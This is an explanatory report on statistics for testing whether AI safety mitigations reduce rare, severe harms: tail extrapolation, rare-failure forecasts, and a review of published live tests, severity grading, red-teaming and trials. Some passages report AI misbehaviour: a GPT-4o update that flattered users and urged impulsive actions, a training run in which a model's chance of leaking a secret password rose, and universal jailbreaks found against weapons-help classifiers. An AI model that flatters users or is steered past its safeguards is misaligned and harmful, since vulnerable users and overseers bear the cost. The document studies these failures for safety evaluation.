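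(loss that one user in M exceeds) × (N/M)^γ

The following invented example shows why the tail index matters:

| | Control | Treated |
|---|---|---|
| Tail index γ | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Loss that 1 user in 1,000 exceeds | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Loss that 1 user in 100,000 exceeds | $20,000 | $25,000 |
| Loss that 1 user in 1,000,000 exceeds | $63,000 | $126,000 |

The mitigation halves the loss at the 99.9th percentile, which a test could measure directly. But at percentiles more extreme than about one user in 32,000, losses are larger with the mitigation than without it.

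The usual way to estimate γ is the Hill estimator, which divides each of the k largest outcomes by the (k+1)th largest and averages the natural logarithms of these ratios. Suppose the five largest losses are $2,200, $2,500, $3,000, $3,800 and $6,200, and the sixth largest is $2,000. The ratios are 1.1, 1.25, 1.5, 1.9 and 3.1, and their logarithms average 0.50, which is the estimate of γ.

Five losses are far too few for a reliable estimate. The standard error of γ is about γ/√k, where k is the number of losses used, so more losses help, but including smaller ones may add values that don't follow the power law. In a test with 100,000 users per arm, 100 users in each arm would exceed the one-in-1,000 loss, and the standard error of γ would be 0.05 in the control arm and 0.07 in the treated arm. Even ignoring all other errors, the 95% interval for the one-in-100,000 loss would run from $13,000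 to $31,000 in the control arm and from $13,000 to $47,000 in the treated arm, so the test could not establish which version has the worse extreme losses.

The difference between the arms' extrapolated losses is an extremal quantile treatment effect. *Estimation and Inference of Extremal Quantile Treatment Effects for Heavy-Tailed Distributions* (Deuber, Li and colleagues, 2023) provides an estimator for it, with confidence intervals. Earlier methods needed at least a few observations beyond the quantile of interest. The new method adapts the Hill estimator to data without random assignment by weighting each person by the inverse of their probability of treatment, which the developer knows in a randomized test. The paper applies the method to the effect of college education on very high wages.

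This estimator assumes a heavy tail, and the result depends strongly on that assumption. If the probability of larger losses in the control arm fell exponentially above $2,000, initially as fast as under the power law, the one-in-100,000 loss would be $6,600 instead of $20,000. A power law also has no upper limit, while a scam victim can lose only what they own or can borrow. Li and Castro-Camilo (2026), in *Tail-Calibrated Estimation of Extreme Quantile Treatment Effects*, therefore use a model that allows heavy, light and bounded tails. Their method has a version for randomized experiments, but they applied it to observational data on extreme rain and snow in the Austrian Alps.

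*A Location-Invariant Estimator of Extremal Quantile Treatment Effects for Heavy-Tailed Distributions* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) corrects a different flaw. Adding the same amount to every outcome in both arms doesn't change the true effect, but it changes the estimate that Deuber and colleagues propose. If a company adds a fixed $1,000 handling cost to every loss in the five-loss example, the Hill estimate falls from 0.50 to 0.37. The extrapolated one-in-100,000 loss, after subtracting the $1,000 again, falls from $20,000 to about $15,500. Yu and colleagues avoid this by using differences between losses, which cancel out any fixed amount. Their method still requires a heavy tail, and their evidence for it comes from mathematical proofs and simulations.

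### Why a five-level score has nothing to extrapolate

All three methods require a continuous outcome. A severity score from 0 to 4 is not continuous, but the formulas would still produce a number from it. In the running example's control arm, 20 of 100,000 users have a score of 4 and the next highest score is 3, so the Hill estimate is the logarithm of 4/3, or 0.29. Extrapolating to one user in a million gives a severity score of 14, although the scale ends at 4. If the same five levels were scored 0, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, the Hill estimate would be eight times as large, even though the harm to users would be the same.

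Level 4 is the worst level on the scale, so the only unknown is how many users reach it. Extrapolating from the lower levels can't give that number either, because no law connects the number of users at level 3 with the number at level 4.

A developer can extrapolate from a continuous risk score, such as the probability that a model gives a severe reply to a particular message. Even if every reply in a small test is harmless, this probability may be one in a billion for one message and one in 1,000 for another. The highest values indicate how close the model came to a failure.

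### Forecasts of rare model behavior

Jones and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere forecast failures by extrapolating from the test messages most likely to produce them. For each test message, they calculate the probability p of the unwanted behavior and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). They take the ten highest-scoring messages and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of messages that score at least as high. Extending the line gives the score that one message in n should exceed, where n is much larger than the number of test messages.

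A straight line on this scale means the exponent of the probability shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of messages grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest message in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4, so the forecast for the riskiest message in 10,000 is 10^(−2.67), or 0.2%, and for the riskiest in 100,000 it is 1.7%.

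The researchers tested such forecasts on messages that asked for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 messages to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. But the first method's average error on the logarithmic scale was still about fifty-fold, so some forecasts must have been very far off. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same help.

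The method assumes that the test messages and the later ones come from the same source. Jones and colleagues note that attackers may adapt to the model, which would break this assumption. Even without such a change, the forecast can fail if the test happens to contain no messages of a rare, dangerous kind. If one message in 100 million is of this kind, a test of a million messages will probably contain none, while a deployment with 10 billion will contain about 100.

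Schwarzer and Niekum took 85,601 real messages that the WildChat dataset marks as toxic and calculated the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. For all eleven open models they tested, the forecast of the highest risk was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the true value was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

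These figures describe a difficult case, because the forecasts used only 44 test messages and the range gives the worst result for each model. Another analysis of one of the models used a similar score, and its forecasts were too low on average with 1,000 test messages but too high with 5,000 or 25,000. The score also covers only the first word or part of a word, and an offensive first word is a weak indicator of serious harm. Still, a developer cannot assume that these forecasts will be too high rather than too low.

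Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its risks are easier to forecast. In a game where a model has to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold. The training needs safeguards, because a model can also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one run without safeguards, the forecasts improved while the highest chance of leaking the password rose from 11% to over 50%. On the toxic messages, the first attempts ruined the models' replies. A gentler version kept the replies normal and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 sets of messages.

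To evaluate a mitigation, a developer would compare forecasts for the model with and without it. Errors that affect both forecasts equally would cancel out, but the mitigation may change the pattern that the forecast extends. For example, a filter that catches crude requests would lower the highest scores in a small test. If rare, disguised requests still got through, the forecasts would show a large reduction in the worst risks, but that reduction would not appear in practice.

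The forecasts are also too coarse for most comparisons. Jones and colleagues used theirs to predict which of two models would write the more effective attack messages for a given budget. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always giving the more common answer. This rose to 79% when the true risks differed more than a hundredfold, but a mitigation that halved severe harm would change the risk only twofold. For now, a developer can make better use of the scores by finding the messages that came closest to a failure, replaying them many times with both versions and having people check the most severe replies.

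## What have published tests of mitigations shown about severe harm?

A limited search of work published through December 2026 found no randomized test of an AI safety mitigation on live users that reports results by severity of harm. Companies may have run such tests without publishing them. The closest published studies either compared groups of live users without grading severity, or graded severity in tests that had no live users.

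### Live tests of new models

The closest published equivalent to a randomized test of a mitigation's effect on severe harm is in OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), a safety document for two new models. OpenAI ran A/B tests and measured how often each model gave undesired responses in sensitive situations. The addendum reports the direction of each change and OpenAI's level of confidence in it, but no rates, sample sizes or severity levels.

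OpenAI also tested the models on difficult prompts, typically long conversations in which an earlier model had already behaved badly. Compared with the models they replaced, the new ones did as follows:

| Area | Model | Difficult prompts | A/B test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | Instant | Slightly worse | Slightly better, low confidence |
| Mental health | Thinking | Better | Slightly better, low confidence |
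| Emotional reliance | Instant | Slightly worse | Worse, low confidence |
| Emotional reliance | Thinking | Slightly worse | Better, high confidence |

The two methods give conflicting results in the first and last rows. The last row shows an improvement in ordinary use and a decline in the hardest conversations, which resembles the pattern that averages can hide. But it doesn't show that severe harm increased, because a difficult prompt can produce a reply that is only mildly bad, and conversations full of an old model's mistakes may be rare once a new model has replaced it.

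OpenAI attributes the uncertainty to the rarity of undesired responses and the small size of its A/B tests. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A test with 100,000 users per arm would include about 70 such people per arm each week. If, hypothetically, one in ten of them received an undesired response, the control arm would have about seven cases. Detecting a 50% reduction in that rate would take about 670,000 users per arm, and more if only severe responses counted.

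These tests also compared whole models. The safety mitigations for GPT-5.1 were largely the same as for GPT-5, so the results can't show what any one mitigation did.

Later documents give even less detail about live results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on difficult self-harm prompts, but that "online experimentation" showed no increase in undesirable responses. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) likewise reports no increase in online tests for self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. Neither document gives a confidence interval, so readers can't tell whether harm stayed the same or the tests were too small to detect a rise.

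On difficult prompts about sexual content involving minors, the share of safe replies was 84.5% for GPT-5.3 Instant and 81.0% for GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI found that this change was not statistically significant. But GPT-5.1 Instant had scored 92.4%, so the share of unsafe replies rose 2.5-fold over three releases. A developer who compares each model only with the one before it could miss such a gradual decline. OpenAI ran these tests without the safeguards that surround the model in ChatGPT, so the figures don't show what users received, and such tests can't evaluate a mitigation that works outside the model, such as a classifier.

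### A live test that measured the wrong thing

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed a review that included a live test.

The A/B test covered a small number of users and relied on aggregate measures, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and usage patterns. These users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but the company had no deployment test for sycophancy and decided to launch. It completed the rollout on a Friday, changed the system prompt late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began a full rollback on Monday.

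The episode is relevant to testing safety mitigations, although the update was not one. Comparing the full distribution of ratings instead of the average would not have solved the problem. People can enjoy flattery that is bad for them, so ratings might have improved at every percentile. The test needed a different outcome measure, such as a grade for how sycophantic each reply was.

In the update, OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, so the A/B test partly measured something the model had been trained to optimize. A developer would have the same problem if it trained a mitigation to score well with an AI judge and then used that judge to score the test. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches based on proxy measures or expert judgment, even when A/B results look good.

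### A 65–80% reduction without a control group

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that an update to ChatGPT's default model had cut undesired responses by 65% to 80% across several areas related to mental health. The company compared responses in production traffic with those of the version released on August 15. It does not describe any random assignment, so changes in the users, the news or the detection method could account for part of the difference. Williams and colleagues found in their replay study that rates of misbehavior can vary more from week to week than between models.

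OpenAI also expanded access to crisis hotlines, sent some sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks. For self-harm, it credits the 65% reduction to both the improved model and additional safeguards.

The company also published two other kinds of comparison. Expressed as reductions in undesired responses, the results are:

| Area | Production traffic, compared with August version | Difficult prompts scored by AI, compared with August version | Difficult conversations rated by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o |
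|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% | About 90% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | About 60% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | About 95% | 42% |

All nine figures show an improvement, so the update probably helped. The size of the improvement is much less certain, because the clinicians used an older model as the baseline and agreed on only 71% to 77% of ratings.

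The figures for difficult prompts may be too high because OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. Suppose an old and a new model each fail on 10% of prompts, but their failures are unrelated. On a test made up of the old model's failures, the new model would succeed about 90% of the time and seem far safer, although the two are equally safe overall.

None of these comparisons separates dangerous responses from minor lapses, so a rise in the dangerous ones could go unnoticed. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) provides limited evidence by reporting results for self-harm instruction requests separately. The share of unsafe replies to those requests fell from 19.5% to 11.0%, a 44% reduction, which is much smaller than the reductions for psychosis and emotional reliance. For extremism, the share rose slightly, from 6.7% to 7.5%.

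### Severity grades without live users

The best published evidence on severity comes from the safe-completion study by Yuan and colleagues. They took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, generated four replies to each prompt with each model, and had an AI judge grade the replies. They compared two products, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. They also ran a controlled experiment with two models that differed only in their safety training, one trained to refuse and the other to give as much help as it safely could.

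The new training penalizes severe violations most heavily because each reply's reward is its helpfulness score multiplied by its safety score, both between 0 and 1. A severe violation has a safety score of 0, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. A very helpful reply with a minor violation might have a reward of 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63.

As mentioned earlier, 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies to biological prompts involved moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. GPT-5 Thinking also gave unsafe replies to these prompts less often, so the share of all replies involving moderate or high harm must have fallen by more than 65%. That share could have risen only if GPT-5 Thinking had given unsafe replies at least 2.9 times as often as o3.

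That result could reflect any of the differences between the two products. In the controlled experiment, the two models were about equally safe on the biological prompts, and the new training again made unsafe replies milder. The overall share of severe replies probably fell there too.

For the main set of 9,000 prompts, the paper's appendix gives severity as a share of all replies, which is the right basis for comparison. Yuan and colleagues report that the new training shifted replies from more severe to less severe categories. This is close to a distributional treatment effect, but it was measured on replies to a fixed set of prompts, not on users, who can rephrase or leave.

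#### What human reviewers found

The researchers also asked people to rate replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior. Three to five reviewers compared each pair of replies without knowing which model had written them. They used a scale of unsafe (0), borderline unsafe (1), borderline safe (2) and safe (3).

| Change with the new training | Controlled experiment | GPT-5 Thinking compared with o3 |
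|---|---|---|
| Average score | 2.51 to 2.57 | 2.46 to 2.59 |
| Unsafe or borderline unsafe | 13% to 10% of replies | 15% to 10% of replies |
| Unsafe (score of 0) | Down 33% | Down 50% |

The average barely moved, but the share of replies in the worst category fell by a third in one comparison and by half in the other. The combined share of unsafe and borderline replies fell by less, about 23% and 33% respectively. The tail therefore seems to have improved most, the opposite of the running example.

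The main weakness is that this scale mixes severity with certainty. A reply that clearly helps someone shoplift could get the same score of 0 as one that clearly helps someone build a bomb. The significance test also treated all ratings as independent, although several reviewers rated each reply. This probably doesn't change the conclusion, because with four reviewers per reply and a correlation of 0.5 between their ratings, the controlled experiment's increase in the average rating would still be about three standard errors from zero.

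The reviewers' ratings don't resolve the one worrying result in the controlled experiment, the small increase in unsafe replies to openly malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. The 2,000 prompts also included harmless and ambiguous requests, which could hide worse results on the malicious ones. Yuan and colleagues infer that the additional failures were mild because severity generally fell on malicious prompts, but that finding also covers hateful and erotic content. To settle the question, they would need to publish the share of all replies to malicious requests about wrongdoing that were moderate or high in severity.

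#### More recent tests

OpenAI's 2026 safety update for ChatGPT introduced safety summaries, short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones. In simulated high-risk cases spread over several conversations, OpenAI found that the update improved safe-response performance by 52% for harm to others and 39% for suicide and self-harm.

Without the starting rates, readers can't tell how much harm this would prevent. Raising the share of safe replies by half would cut unsafe replies by a third if the share rose from 40% to 60%, but by three quarters if it rose from 60% to 90%. OpenAI published no severity grades for the remaining failures.

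In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests, including in "high-severity scenarios". Severity here describes the situation in the prompt. A model can fail less often in such situations and still produce worse replies when it fails.

### Refusal rates and red-teaming

A developer can also test a mitigation by paying people to defeat it, which is called red-teaming. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) red-teamed classifiers that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

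Their best-known figure, a refusal rate of 0.05%, comes from a shadow deployment, in which a classifier runs on real traffic without blocking anything. The previous version's rate was 0.38%. This rate measures the burden on legitimate users, since most people whose requests the classifier flags probably mean no harm. It does not measure how many dangerous replies the classifier misses, so a classifier that flagged nothing would have a perfect rate of 0%.

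To test the worst case, red-teamers looked for a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight dangerous questions. In more than 1,700 hours of work on the final system, nobody found one that produced answers to all eight as detailed as an unprotected model's.

Red-teaming can also compare two mitigations, but successful attacks are so rare that the results are imprecise. Cunningham and colleagues found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against an older design and two in 226,000 attempts against a newer one that reads each reply together with the request. The newer design's rate is less than half as high, but the difference could be due to chance. The newer design received about a quarter of all attempts, so if the two were equally strong, it would be expected to have 3.7 of the 15 vulnerabilities and would have two or fewer about 25% of the time. This calculation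 assumes that attempts are independent, but attackers build on their earlier ones.

A failed search for attacks doesn't prove that none exist. For an intermediate version of the system, no participant in the bounty program found a strategy that produced fully detailed answers to every question. Expert attackers outside the program then found universal strategies, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

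The number of severe outputs a system prevents depends on how hard it is to defeat, how many people try, and how long they persist, so even a perfect measure of the first would not be enough to determine that number. A developer could measure it by running the classifier in both arms and letting it block replies only in the treated arm. A model other than the classifier would have to judge the outputs, so that it could recognize severe ones the classifier misses.

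### Randomized trials with safety outcomes

Two published trials did assign people at random and measure safety, but neither tested a mitigation for harmful AI outputs in a large product.

In *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, Campellone, Flom and colleagues compared two versions of the mental health chatbot Woebot over two weeks. They assigned 81 adults to a version that used a language model with several safeguards and 79 to a version that followed fixed rules. Neither group used the language model without safeguards, so the trial can't show what the safeguards achieved. The researchers suggest a future study that removes the safeguards one at a time.

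The trial had no serious adverse events. By the rule of three, zero events in 81 people is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.7%, or 3,700 per 100,000. At the running example's control rate of 20 level 4 cases per 100,000, a group of 81 would have no cases 98% of the time. The trial also excluded people who had attempted suicide in the past year or had a suicidal plan or intent, and a bad reply could be most dangerous for them.

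Campellone and colleagues reviewed all 2,207 replies from the language model and found no violations of the predefined rules. If the replies were independent, the upper limit on the violation rate would be 0.14%. But they came from only 81 people, and problems can cluster within one person's conversations. Reviewers considered four replies undesirable, though not violations, and three of these came from one session in which the chatbot answered a user in Spanish. The paper's discussion of limitations calls those three replies a "guardrail break", although its results section counts no failures. In the fourth, the chatbot told a user with a hangover that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories". No rule prohibited such a reply, but it could harm someone with an alcohol problem.

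The second trial has better outcome measures but concerns harm done by people. Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Taming toxic talk*, invited Reddit users to talk with a chatbot after moderators removed one of their toxic comments. The 893 who agreed were randomly assigned to a chatbot conversation or a control group. The researchers tracked each person's average toxicity over the following four weeks, the share of their comments above a toxicity threshold, and whether moderators removed any more of their comments. For the 497 people in the second wave, they also recorded whether Reddit suspended their accounts.

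These outcomes cover both average and more serious behavior, and none of them changed significantly. But the trial could have detected only a large effect on suspensions. It split 497 people among three groups. Even with two equal groups, if Reddit had suspended 10% of the control group, the rate in the other group would have had to fall to about 4% for an 80% chance of detection.

The trial also shows why the choice of outcome matters. In the second wave, 34% of conversations included some self-reflection, and several users thanked the chatbot. A developer who measured only conversation quality might have judged the program a success. But Foote and colleagues found that users who had been more toxic beforehand were more likely to have hostile conversations. Since a small group of users posts a large share of toxic comments, the chatbot may have been received best by the users who were causing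 the least harm.
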